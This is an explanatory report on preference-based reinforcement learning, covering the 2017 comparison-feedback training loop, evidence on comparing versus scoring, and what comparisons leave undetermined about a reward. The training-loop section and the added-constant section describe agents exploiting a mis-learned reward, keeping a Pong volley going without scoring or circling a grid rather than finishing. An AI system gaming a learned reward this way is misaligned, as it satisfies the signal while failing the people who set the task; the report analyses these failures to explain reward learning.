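# How pairwise comparison feedback shapes the loss, the queries and the optimiser in preference-based reinforcement learning

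## How an agent is trained from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer agent from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that a program computes after each action, and somebody has to write that program. With preferences, a person instead compares pairs of the agent's behaviours and picks the better one, many hundreds of times, and the training procedure uses those picks to train the agent. Researchers have used this method on simulated robots and Atari games, and a closely related method helps to train language models.

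### States, actions, rewards and three kinds of feedback

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to learn to walk. Its *state* at each moment consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the height of its body. It performs an *action*, which is a set of forces at the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. It is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

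A *reward* is a number attached to a state and an action. Some tasks have a natural reward. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the distance covered by a robot learning to walk. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so that the return equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so it needs rewards.

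The same terms apply to a language model, where the prompt is the state and the answer is the behaviour.

When no program supplies the reward, a person can give information about it in different forms. Suppose the robot shuffles forward for a second and then topples. Someone who rates that behaviour four out of ten has given a *score*, an absolute grade for a single behaviour. Someone who takes the controls and walks the robot properly across the floor has given a *demonstration*, an example of the wanted behaviour, which an expert program could also provide. Someone who watches the topple next to a clip in which the robot falls over at once, and prefers the topple, has made a *pairwise comparison*. The comparison records which clip the person prefers but not how good either one is, and both may be very bad.

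### The training loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the system that many later papers use as a reference point. The two-legged machine just described is the Walker, one of their test robots, so it can serve as the example for one pass through the loop.

The agent acts first. Its network starts with random weights, so the robot thrashes about and falls. These early failures are still useful. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons from a policy that had not yet learned anything.

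Next, the system cuts *segments*, which are short sequences of observations and actions, out of the trajectories. For the robots, each segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or between 15 and 60 time steps depending on the task. A *query* is a pair of segments that a person is asked to compare, and the *acquisition rule* decides which query to ask next. The two segments generally start from different states, which makes the answers harder to interpret. For example, a person may prefer a clip because the robot was already upright when it began, not because the robot then behaved better. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used them anyway and reported good results. Part of their remedy was to tell the people who judged Atari clips to ignore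 how the agent had got into its situation.

A person then compares the two clips. The contractors who judged the Walker had short written instructions to prefer the clip in which the centre of the robot, the joint where its three limbs meet, moves to the right. If the clips were about equal on that, they were to prefer the one in which the centre is higher. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The system stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" answers. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

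The fourth step fits a *reward model*, a learned function that assigns a number to behaviour so that an agent can train to raise it. For the robots, this was a small neural network with two layers of 64 units that took in one observation and one action and put out one number. Because the person had judged whole clips rather than single steps, Christiano and colleagues added up the model's numbers over each clip and fitted the model to give the preferred clip the higher total as far as possible. Suppose the person preferred a clip in which the robot lurches to the right over one in which it sits down, but the model's totals are 2.0 for the lurch and 2.5 for sitting down. The fitting procedure then adjusts the network's weights to raise the first total relative to the second.

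That one answer doesn't show which moment of the lurch made the person prefer the clip. A choice between two clips may cover 120 time steps, and it takes many choices before the high numbers go to rightward movement and not to, say, a bend of the knee that happened to go with it. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem. They also point out that adding up the numbers step by step assumes that the person's standards can be broken down by step. If the person reacts to something that the state description leaves out, the breakdown will contain errors.

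The last step is to train the policy. The optimiser can treat the reward model's output as if it came from the environment, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Christiano and colleagues say that any algorithm suited to the domain could solve it.

The loop then starts again. This repetition matters because a robot that has learned to stand reaches states that no early clip contained, so the reward model has no data on them. Christiano and colleagues tested training without repetition by gathering all the comparisons at the start, using a program that knew the true score in place of a person. On Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only half of the game, and the agent avoided losing points but did not score any, keeping up the same volley indefinitely.

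In practice, the steps don't always run in strict order. In the 2017 system, acting, asking for comparisons and fitting the reward model ran in parallel as three processes that passed data to one another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for comparing such systems, describe the procedure as two alternating steps, one for the agent and one for the reward model. Either way, the person sees very little of the agent's behaviour. An Atari run in the 2017 system lasted 50 million time steps and used 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, so the clips shown add up to 275,000 steps, about half of one per cent of the run.

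### The 2017 design and what came before it

The loop does not specify how long the clips should be, how a difference in reward relates to a person's choice, what the fit should minimise, which pairs to show, or which optimiser to run. Christiano and colleagues settled these points as follows.

| Part of the design | Choice made in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Comparisons of two clips, each one to two seconds long |
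| Statistical model | A Bradley-Terry likelihood applied to the summed rewards of each clip, with an allowance for random answers 10% of the time |
| Training loss | Cross-entropy between the predicted and the actual choices |
| Acquisition rule | Show the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most |
| Policy optimiser | TRPO for the robots, A2C for the Atari games |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of A's reward minus B's. Cross-entropy is a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, and under this model it becomes the *logistic loss*, the negative log-likelihood of the observed comparisons. An ensemble is a set of models fitted to different random samples of the same data. The system usually used three models, drew up ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and kept those on which their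 predictions varied most. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and A2C (advantage actor-critic) are both policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters in the direction that raises expected reward.

The combination worked well enough to become standard. With 700 comparisons, it came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robot tasks, although the curves for real human feedback each come from a single run. With 900 queries and less than an hour of a person's time, it also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

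Some systems learned from comparisons before 2017, but they used different components. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had an expert compare each new whole trajectory with the best one so far, and fitted the answers with a loss that requires a fixed margin between winner and loser. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used short clips that began in a common state, and drew likely policies directly from a probability distribution, without a reward model. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a system to rank the actions available in each state, without using numeric rewards in the ranking itself.

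### Does the first choice fix the others?

A designer who has chosen to collect comparisons, the first row of the table, still has decisions to make among the other four. Comparisons are yes-or-no data about differences, which suits a Bradley-Terry model, and that model leads to the logistic loss. Each answer carries little information, which is a reason to pick questions by disagreement. The estimated reward keeps changing during training, which is a reason to use a policy-gradient method.

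Pairwise comparisons do not by themselves determine the loss, the optimiser or the rule for choosing queries. Wirth and colleagues list half a dozen different losses and likelihoods that researchers had fitted to comparisons by 2017. Lee and colleagues used the same Bradley-Terry model and logistic loss with two optimisers, PPO and SAC. PPO is *on-policy*, which means it learns only from behaviour the current policy has just produced, while SAC is *off-policy* and also reuses stored behaviour from earlier policies. Both learned, and the version with SAC did better in most of the environments. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) report in *PB²* that the method they regard as the state of the art picks its queries at random.

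But alternatives show only that a choice is not required. Researchers who chose differently may have made different assumptions about how humans answer, accepted worse performance, or simply had different software available. Distinguishing these cases requires more than a yes-or-no answer, so this report uses three grades of dependence.

A design choice is *necessary* if the data require it, whatever the designer believes. For example, adding the same constant to the reward of every step in two clips of equal length does not change how the clips compare. A system that learns only from such comparisons must therefore either leave the zero point of the reward open or set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues set it by shifting the learned rewards to average zero.

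A design choice is *conditional* if it follows from the data only under some further assumption. The logistic loss is an example. A designer who accepts the Bradley-Terry model and wants the reward that makes the observed answers most probable must minimise this loss, but one who doubts the model can choose from several.

A design choice is *customary* if it was adopted out of habit or convenience. In their Atari experiments, for example, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05, which let them keep the optimiser settings they used with the real game score. They note that changing the settings would have been equivalent.

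Assigning a grade also takes care because comparisons are seldom used alone. The 2017 system combined them with a neural reward model, a limited amount of human time and a reward that changed while the policy was training, and any of these may be the cause of a design choice that seems to follow from using comparisons. The choice of optimiser is the clearest example. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy gradients because the learned reward keeps changing, but a reward model fitted to scores during training would keep changing too.

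## Why people are asked to compare rather than to score or demonstrate

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than demonstrate each task or score each clip. They avoided demonstrations for a practical reason that applies only to some tasks. The case against scores is harder to assess because it depends on both how people form judgements and how the designer fits the reward model.

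### Behaviour that people can recognise but not perform

A designer who has demonstrations can train the policy to copy them (imitation learning), or infer a reward that would explain them and train on that (inverse reinforcement learning). Either way, somebody has to perform the task first. The simulated robots in the 2017 experiments have bodies unlike a person's, and they take between 10 and 40 actions a second. Hardly anyone could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip at that rate, but most people can tell from a short clip whether it landed upright. Christiano and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot to move forward on one leg, using 800 queries and again taking less than an hour.

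The third new behaviour is a weaker example of the need for comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent learned to keep level with the other cars from about 1,300 queries. A person could presumably have demonstrated this with a joystick, so comparisons were convenient but not necessary.

One drawback of doing without demonstrations is that the agent has to find good behaviour by chance before people can prefer it. The racing game Enduro requires overtaking, which random driving rarely achieves. The agent had trouble learning to overtake when a program compared clips by their true game score. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and an agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained directly on the game score.

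People judge the agent's behaviour instead of performing the task themselves because demonstrating it can be difficult. That difficulty doesn't explain why they compare two clips instead of scoring each one, since someone who can recognise a good backflip can also mark it out of ten, as a gymnastics judge does.

### Why scores seem to carry more information

A pairwise comparison is an *ordinal* judgement, which only orders two items, while a score is a *cardinal* judgement, which places one item on a numerical scale. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with image search. A person can rate an image's relevance to the query "Internet" from 0 to 100, or pick the more relevant of two images. The rating has about a hundred possible values, and the choice has only two.

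There is a simple argument that scores must be at least as useful as comparisons. If a person gives one robot clip a 6 and another a 4, we can tell from the scores that the first clip wins, but we can't recover the scores from knowing only which clip won. More generally, processing data cannot add information about the quantity that produced it, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Converting scores into comparisons is a form of processing, so an estimate based on the comparisons could never beat the best estimate based on the scores.

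The inequality is sound, but the argument holds only if a comparison worked out from two scores is as accurate as one a person makes when looking at both items. That would be true if people compared by silently scoring each item and subtracting. If they compare in some other way, a direct comparison is a separate measurement with its own errors, and the inequality does not apply to it. Scores probably have larger errors, because one person's 6 may be another's 8, and the same person may become stricter as a session goes on.

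### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues tested the premise on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They set seven tasks and recruited 100 people for each. Each participant was randomly assigned either to give every item a number or to see the items in pairs and choose the one they thought should have the larger number. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, then counted how often the order was wrong in each version. A tie between two scores counted as half an error. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, have no correct answer, so error there means how often participants contradicted one another.

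*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a later paper by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), includes the same tasks with some different figures. The table gives the error rates from both papers, with the comparison version first in each cell.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time for the task, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s |
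| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 s / 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |

In the 2014 figures, direct comparisons had the lower error on all seven tasks, which is hard to explain if people compare items by scoring them first. But the most striking gap, for city distances, shrinks from 29 points to 3 in the 2015 table. The two papers seem to use the same data, since most of the median times match. The times that don't match suggest a mistake in one of the tables, since 144 seconds is listed for comparing misspelled texts in 2014 and for scoring distances in 2015. The results for circles, piano notes and ages are safer to rely on because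 they hardly change.

Judging taglines is the task most like judging an agent's behaviour, since it calls for an opinion on quality and has no right answer. On that task, comparisons did better by 2 points in 2014 and worse by 2 points in 2015. The comparison version may have taken less time partly because it grouped the items in pairs and so asked for fewer answers, and the times don't show how long a single judgement takes.

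### How much noise comparisons can afford

Comparisons have a lower error rate per answer, but each one gives less information than a score. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two effects trade off when a researcher combines many answers to estimate the quality of every item.

Suppose there are *d* items, each with a true quality between −B and B, and a budget of *n* judgements. A score is the item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. In a comparison, the person picks the first item if its quality minus the second's, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation *c*, is positive. This is the Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic. The theorem concerns the best possible estimator's worst-case squared error, averaged over the items. It assumes that *n* is large, that the judgements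 are spread evenly over all items or all pairs, and that the researcher knows B and *c*.

- With scores, the error is exactly *d s*²/*n*.
- With comparisons, it lies between 0.0008 κ *d c*²/*n* and (5/κ²) *d c*²/*n*.

Here κ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an item of the highest possible quality beats one of the lowest. When p is close to 1, κ is tiny and the upper bound becomes very large. This reflects a real difficulty, since if one item wins every time, the answers don't show how much better it is.

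Both errors contain the factor *d*/*n*, so doubling the number of judgements halves the error with scores and both bounds on the error with comparisons. Collecting more data therefore doesn't increase either format's advantage, and the choice depends on how large *s* is relative to *c* and B.

The theorem can't settle that choice in the following example. There are 10 clips with qualities between −1 and 1, and a budget of 900 judgements, enough for 90 scores per clip or 20 comparisons of each pair. The comparison noise *c* is 2, so the best possible clip beats the worst 84% of the time and κ is about 0.13. The scores are twice as noisy, with *s* equal to 4. The error with scores is 10 × 16/900, or about 0.18, while the error with comparisons is between 0.000005 and 12.5. The upper bound is uninformative, because a guess within the permitted range can be off by at most 2, a squared error of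 4.

In this example, the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if scores are about 17 times as noisy, and for scores only if they have about a hundredth of the noise. Between those levels, it doesn't establish which is better. Even in the most favourable case, where κ is 1/4, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one.

In simulations with B and *c* both set to 1, Shah and colleagues found in 2015 that the error per item with comparisons was between 0 and 9 times *d*/*n*. At a factor of 9, comparisons and scores would be equally accurate if scores were three times as noisy. At smaller factors, a smaller difference in noise would be enough.

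The researchers also tested both formats on the three tasks with suitable data, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group and estimating the true values from their answers. The squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores on the distance task, and 0.444 and 0.508 respectively for piano notes. On the spelling task, where the two formats had been about equally noisy, scores were level or very slightly better, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons. Comparisons gave the better ranking on all three tasks. Even for spelling, their Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.277, against 0.129 for scores.

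The 2014 paper recommends collecting a few answers in both formats on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing a format. A designer who needs preference-based learning usually has no such items, because knowing a clip's true value would mean already having a reward for it.

### Ratings and comparisons of language model answers

Answers from a language model have no true score either, so researchers check whether rating them and comparing them lead to the same verdict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated the 1,000 answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the answers in pairs and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the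 judgements of three of them. They then converted the ratings into rankings and checked these against the direct comparisons.

The two formats produced different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs. Most of these mismatches involve ties. In 45% of all pairs, one format resulted in a tie and the other in a winner, and in only 14% did the two formats result in opposite winners. However, among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

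Some of this disagreement would have appeared without any change of format, because people disagree with each other anyway. Bansal and colleagues checked how often a fourth worker's comparison matched the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%, so switching the format produced about as much disagreement as switching the person. Format may still have some effect, because the 63.1% compares three workers with three, who should agree more often than one worker with three. But different people used the two formats, so the 59.4% can't be attributed to format alone.

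The workers' explanations suggest that people notice different things when comparing than when rating. In one case, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who rated the answers marked the dense one down heavily for not following the instructions and gave the dull one an average score.

The choice of format also affected how the trained systems were evaluated. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human ones were too expensive at that scale. For each new instruction, Alpaca generated 64 answers and the reward model picked the best. Human judges then compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. Alpaca won 33.9% of these comparisons without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained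 on comparisons. When the judges instead rated each answer on its own, training on comparisons no longer had an advantage, adding 4.3 points where training on ratings added 5. A study that tests its agent only with comparisons may therefore overstate the benefit of training on them.

Two later studies had the same people use every format, although neither concerns answers to open-ended instructions. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three formats. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or said only which of two was better. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

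| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Plain comparison was barely more consistent than judging translations one at a time. The translators agreed most when they saw two translations together and still assessed each one in detail. Part of the benefit usually credited to comparisons may therefore come from seeing two items at once, which a designer could also get by asking people to score items in pairs. The evidence is limited because the translators did the single-item work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, and because marking errors is not the same as giving an overall grade. Song and colleagues estimate that plain comparison costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

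The clearest result in favour of comparisons comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, both with scores from 1 to 5 and in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores. Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 scores, which alone would favour comparisons, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Comparisons gave a ranking in arbitrary units, so the researchers still needed scores to tie it to the five-point scale. For this they used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

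*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides data for a larger test on language models. It includes 18,750 ratings of single answers to open-ended prompts, 25 per answer, and 12,500 judgements of pairs of answers.

### When the scores are perfect

Comparisons can also have an advantage unrelated to human judgement. Christiano and colleagues compared two versions of their system, both using an oracle, a program with access to the true reward. In one, the oracle supplied the exact total reward for each clip, and they fitted the reward model to these totals by minimising squared error, the square of the gap between the predicted and true totals. In the other, which was the usual version, the oracle only indicated which clip had the higher total.

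On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better. On the Atari games the two versions often performed very differently, but neither was consistently ahead.

The oracle computes each comparison from the two totals, so the data processing argument holds in full in this experiment. The totals contain all the information in the comparisons, and a difference in information can't explain this result. Christiano and colleagues think the likely cause is the scale of the rewards, which varies a great deal in the robot tasks. If one clip has a true total of 200 and the model predicts 180, the squared error is 400. If two other clips have totals of 1 and 2 and the model predicts 2 and 1, their squared errors add up to only 2. The fit therefore concentrates on the first clip and may leave the other two in the wrong order. With comparisons, the model only has to predict which clip is better, so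 the large totals matter much less.

The Atari results fit this account. The researchers clipped the Atari rewards, so the model in effect predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative, and very large totals did not arise. They could not clip the robots' rewards, because the relative size of the rewards matters for learning to move.

The advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks therefore depends on how the alternative was trained. Comparisons did better than fitting unscaled totals by squared error, but rescaling the totals or choosing a loss less sensitive to large values might have narrowed the gap.

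The experiment also can't show whether people are more consistent when they compare, because the oracle makes no mistakes in either format. Christiano and colleagues report only that, in their experience, it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. In tests on those tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except that one four-legged robot learned better from people, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number from the oracle or slightly worse. All the tests with scores used the oracle, so nobody knows whether the same contractors would have trained the robots less well by scoring clips.

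## What comparisons reveal about a reward and what they leave open

When people compare clips, their random mistakes tend to average out as the answers accumulate. But two different rewards can lead to the same answers to every possible query, and then no number of comparisons will show which one the person has in mind. The designer needs to know which rewards can't be told apart from the data, and whether training on the wrong one would produce a different agent.

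### Rewards that fit the same data

A type of data *identifies* a reward if an unlimited amount of it would rule out every reward but one. If several rewards would still fit equally well, the reward is only *partially identifiable*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) group together rewards that would produce exactly the same data. Unlimited data show which group contains the true reward, but if a learning algorithm returns one member of that group, that choice comes from the algorithm and not from the person's answers.

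How large the groups are depends, oddly enough, on whether people make mistakes.

### How mistakes show the size of a difference

If a person never makes a mistake, their comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose the walking robot strides in clip A, shuffles in clip B and falls over in clip C, and the person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C every time. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these answers, but so do 100, 2 and 0, or any other three numbers in the same order.

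Now suppose the person sometimes picks the worse clip, and does so more often when the two are close. Over many repetitions, they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability p of preferring the better clip is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in reward. Solving for d gives ln(p/(1 − p)), so the two differences are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Adding them, A's reward is about 3 higher than C's, so the model predicts that the person will prefer A to C about 95% of the time. If the actual rate were 80%, the model would be wrong for these clips.

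To convert percentages into reward differences, we had to assume a *link function*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Using the normal curve of the Thurstone model as the link hardly changes the results in practice. The gap between B and C becomes 1.9 times the gap between A and B instead of 2.0 times, and the prediction for A over C is 96%.

Other assumptions can greatly change the inferred rewards. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, contrast two versions of the Bradley-Terry model. In the usual one, the probability of preferring an item with reward a to one with reward b is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), the logistic function of a − b. In the other, rewards are positive and the probability is a/(a + b). If A is preferred to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, the second version makes A's reward 2.7 times B's and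 B's reward 7.3 times C's. Setting C's reward to 1 gives 7.3 for B and about 20 for A. The gap between A and B is then about twice the gap between B and C, whereas in the usual version it is about half.

More comparisons of clips wouldn't show which version is right. The rewards in the second version are the exponentials of those in the first, so both versions predict a 95% chance that A is preferred to C, and they agree on every other pair. Without further assumptions, comparisons give only the order of the rewards. Inferring the differences between rewards requires assuming a link function, and part of that assumption can't be tested with comparisons.

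### Shift and scale

Even a designer who knows that the link is logistic can't determine the reward completely, because adding a constant to every clip's reward leaves the differences unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on inferring preference strength, cites the classical result that the Bradley-Terry model determines the rewards of a fixed set of items up to one added constant if the comparisons are strongly connected. This means that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If one clip has won all its comparisons, no chain of wins leads to it from the others, and its best-fitting reward is infinite. If the clips fall into two sets that nobody has compared with each other, each set has its own unknown constant.

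Comparisons for language models usually have these gaps because people compare answers to the same prompt, not to different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the unknown constant can then differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model gives 5 to a poem and 1 to a piece of code, the code may be just as good. Training can ignore these constants because they don't affect which answer is best for each prompt, and the language model doesn't choose its prompts. The same is true for a robot if people compare only trajectories that begin in the same state. The constants do matter if someone treats the rewards as grades and, for example, withholds every answer that scores below 2.

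Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward open. The Bradley-Terry model can include a *temperature* τ, which sets the amount of noise by dividing the difference in reward before the logistic function is applied. Differences of 1 and 2 at a temperature of 1 give the same probabilities as differences of 10 and 20 at a temperature of 10. Someone who prefers A to B 73% of the time may see a small difference and judge carefully, or see a large one and judge carelessly. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by convention, requiring the weights in the reward to add up to 1.

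Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, unless training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. In that case, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty, so a designer who adjusts the penalty by trial and error also compensates for the unknown scale of the rewards.

That works only if there is one scale to compensate for. Suppose a person reads short answers carefully but skims long ones. They will pick the better of two long answers less reliably, and a model that assumes constant noise will estimate that long answers differ less in quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when attention varies between comparisons, a range of combinations of reward, attention and default habits can explain the same choices, unless the designer adds further restrictions.

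### Comparing trajectories with unlimited data

Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined about a reward when people compare stretches of behaviour. They assumed a finite environment, unlimited data and, for noisy comparisons, logistic noise at a known temperature. In their analysis, a *fragment* is a section of any length from a trajectory, and a *lottery* is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each.

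| What people compare | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise | Only the reward for transitions that cannot happen |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | A common shift, shaping, and the reward for transitions the agent can never reach |
| Fragments, without noise | At least the scale and the reward for impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero |
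| Whole trajectories, without noise | At least a common shift, shaping, the scale and the reward for unreachable transitions |
| Lotteries over trajectories, without noise | Exactly a common shift, shaping, the scale and the reward for unreachable transitions |

*Shaping* moves reward from one moment to another. Suppose a designer gives the robot 5 extra points when it stands up and subtracts them when it falls or the episode ends. Without discounting, the bonus cancels over a whole trajectory that starts with the robot on the ground, so comparisons of whole trajectories can't reveal it. Comparisons of fragments can, because a fragment may include the bonus but not the subtraction. Shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best.

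The first row of the table is the most surprising because the comparisons leave nothing open that could matter in this environment, not even the reward's zero point. They can determine the zero point because fragments can differ in length. A person can compare one step with an empty fragment, and the answer indicates whether that step is better or worse than nothing. In systems like the one Christiano and colleagues built, comparisons can't determine the zero point because both clips in each query have the same length.

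Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity in the reward is a problem only if it changes what the designer wants to compute. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy, it makes no difference which one the algorithm returns. Most kinds of data they studied are enough to find the best policy in the environment where people made the comparisons. The exception is noise-free comparisons of fragments or whole trajectories in environments where chance affects the outcome.

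The conclusion can fail when the agent moves to a different environment. In a simulator where the robot never slips, no clip shows slipping, so the comparisons don't constrain the reward for it. If the robot then walks on a real floor, its reward for slipping depends on how the reward network extrapolates.

### An added constant that keeps the agent from finishing

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a small grid where each step earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. If each step earned +1 instead, the best policy would be to never reach it.

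A slightly richer grid shows why comparisons don't prevent this. Suppose a step on a smooth tile earns −1 and a step on a rough tile earns −2. The goal is four smooth tiles away, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it or after 100 steps. People compare two-step clips. A clip with two smooth tiles totals −2 and a clip with one smooth and one rough tile totals −3, so people prefer the smoother clip 73% of the time. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 2 and 1, but the difference is still 1, so the rate is still 73%.

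The effect on the policy is drastic, however.

| Behaviour | Total with the true reward | Total after adding 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal (4 steps) | −4 | 4 |
| Circle on smooth tiles (100 steps) | −100 | 100 |

Setting the average reward to zero, as the 2017 system did, doesn't help. If the clips contain equal numbers of smooth and rough tiles, a smooth tile then gets a reward of 0.5 and a rough tile gets −0.5. Walking to the goal earns 2, while circling earns 50.

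One solution is to make every episode last 100 steps. Adding 2 to the reward at each step then adds 200 to every trajectory's return and leaves their order unchanged. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, so often use fixed-length episodes. In Knox and colleagues' grid experiments, where episodes could end early, the standard method failed catastrophically without a correction, with both simulated and human preferences.

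Another solution is to show people clips that continue past the end of the episode, and to fix the reward after the end at zero. Suppose that in one clip the agent steps onto the goal and then nothing happens for a step, while in the other it wanders on smooth tiles for two more steps. With the true reward, the clips total −1 and −2, and people tend to prefer the one that finishes. With the shifted reward, they total 1 and 2, and the model would predict the opposite preference, so people's answers can distinguish the two rewards. This works if people judge the clips by their total reward, a premise that Knox and colleagues dispute.

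### A certain result against a gamble

Knowing the order of several results is enough to pick the best one when the agent can choose among them directly. It may not be enough when the agent's actions only set the probability of each result. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to lead to a win or to a loss, which earns −10. The risky action is better if the win earns 11, because it then averages 0.5, but worse if the win earns 9, because it then averages −0.5. In both cases, a person who compares the three results without mistakes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so their answers can't show which action is better.

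The order of clips A, B and C doesn't show whether getting B for certain is better than an even gamble between A and C. Noisy answers help only as far as the link function is right. With the usual version of the Bradley-Terry model, the rates of 73% and 88% gave rewards of 3, 2 and 0, so the gamble averages 1.5 and B is better. With the other version, the same rates gave 20, 7.3 and 1, so the gamble averages about 10.4 and is better than B. Both versions fit the data equally well, so two designers with the same data would train their agents to make opposite choices between B and the gamble.

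Asking people about gambles avoids this. If a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, then B's reward lies two-thirds of the way from C's to A's. The method comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, and it explains why Skalse and colleagues find that comparing lotteries is enough to find the best policy, even without noise. However, it requires people to compare probabilities, which is harder than comparing two clips.

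Knox and colleagues also show that comparing short clips can fail to reveal the best route even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can finish in one step with a reward of −10, or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The longer route is better because its total is −8. If its steps have a reward of −6 each, its total is −12 and it is worse. In both cases, people who compare single steps without mistakes will prefer each step of the longer route to the one-step route, so their answers don't show which route is better.

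### Do ordinal data limit what training can achieve?

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that the same difficulty affects language models. A model that can't tell two kinds of question apart has to treat them alike, so choosing how to answer is like betting on which kind it has been given. They describe a pretrained model as a collection of ready-made strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which question. They also assume there are far more possible questions than strategies or internal representations, so the model can't always pick the best strategy for each one.

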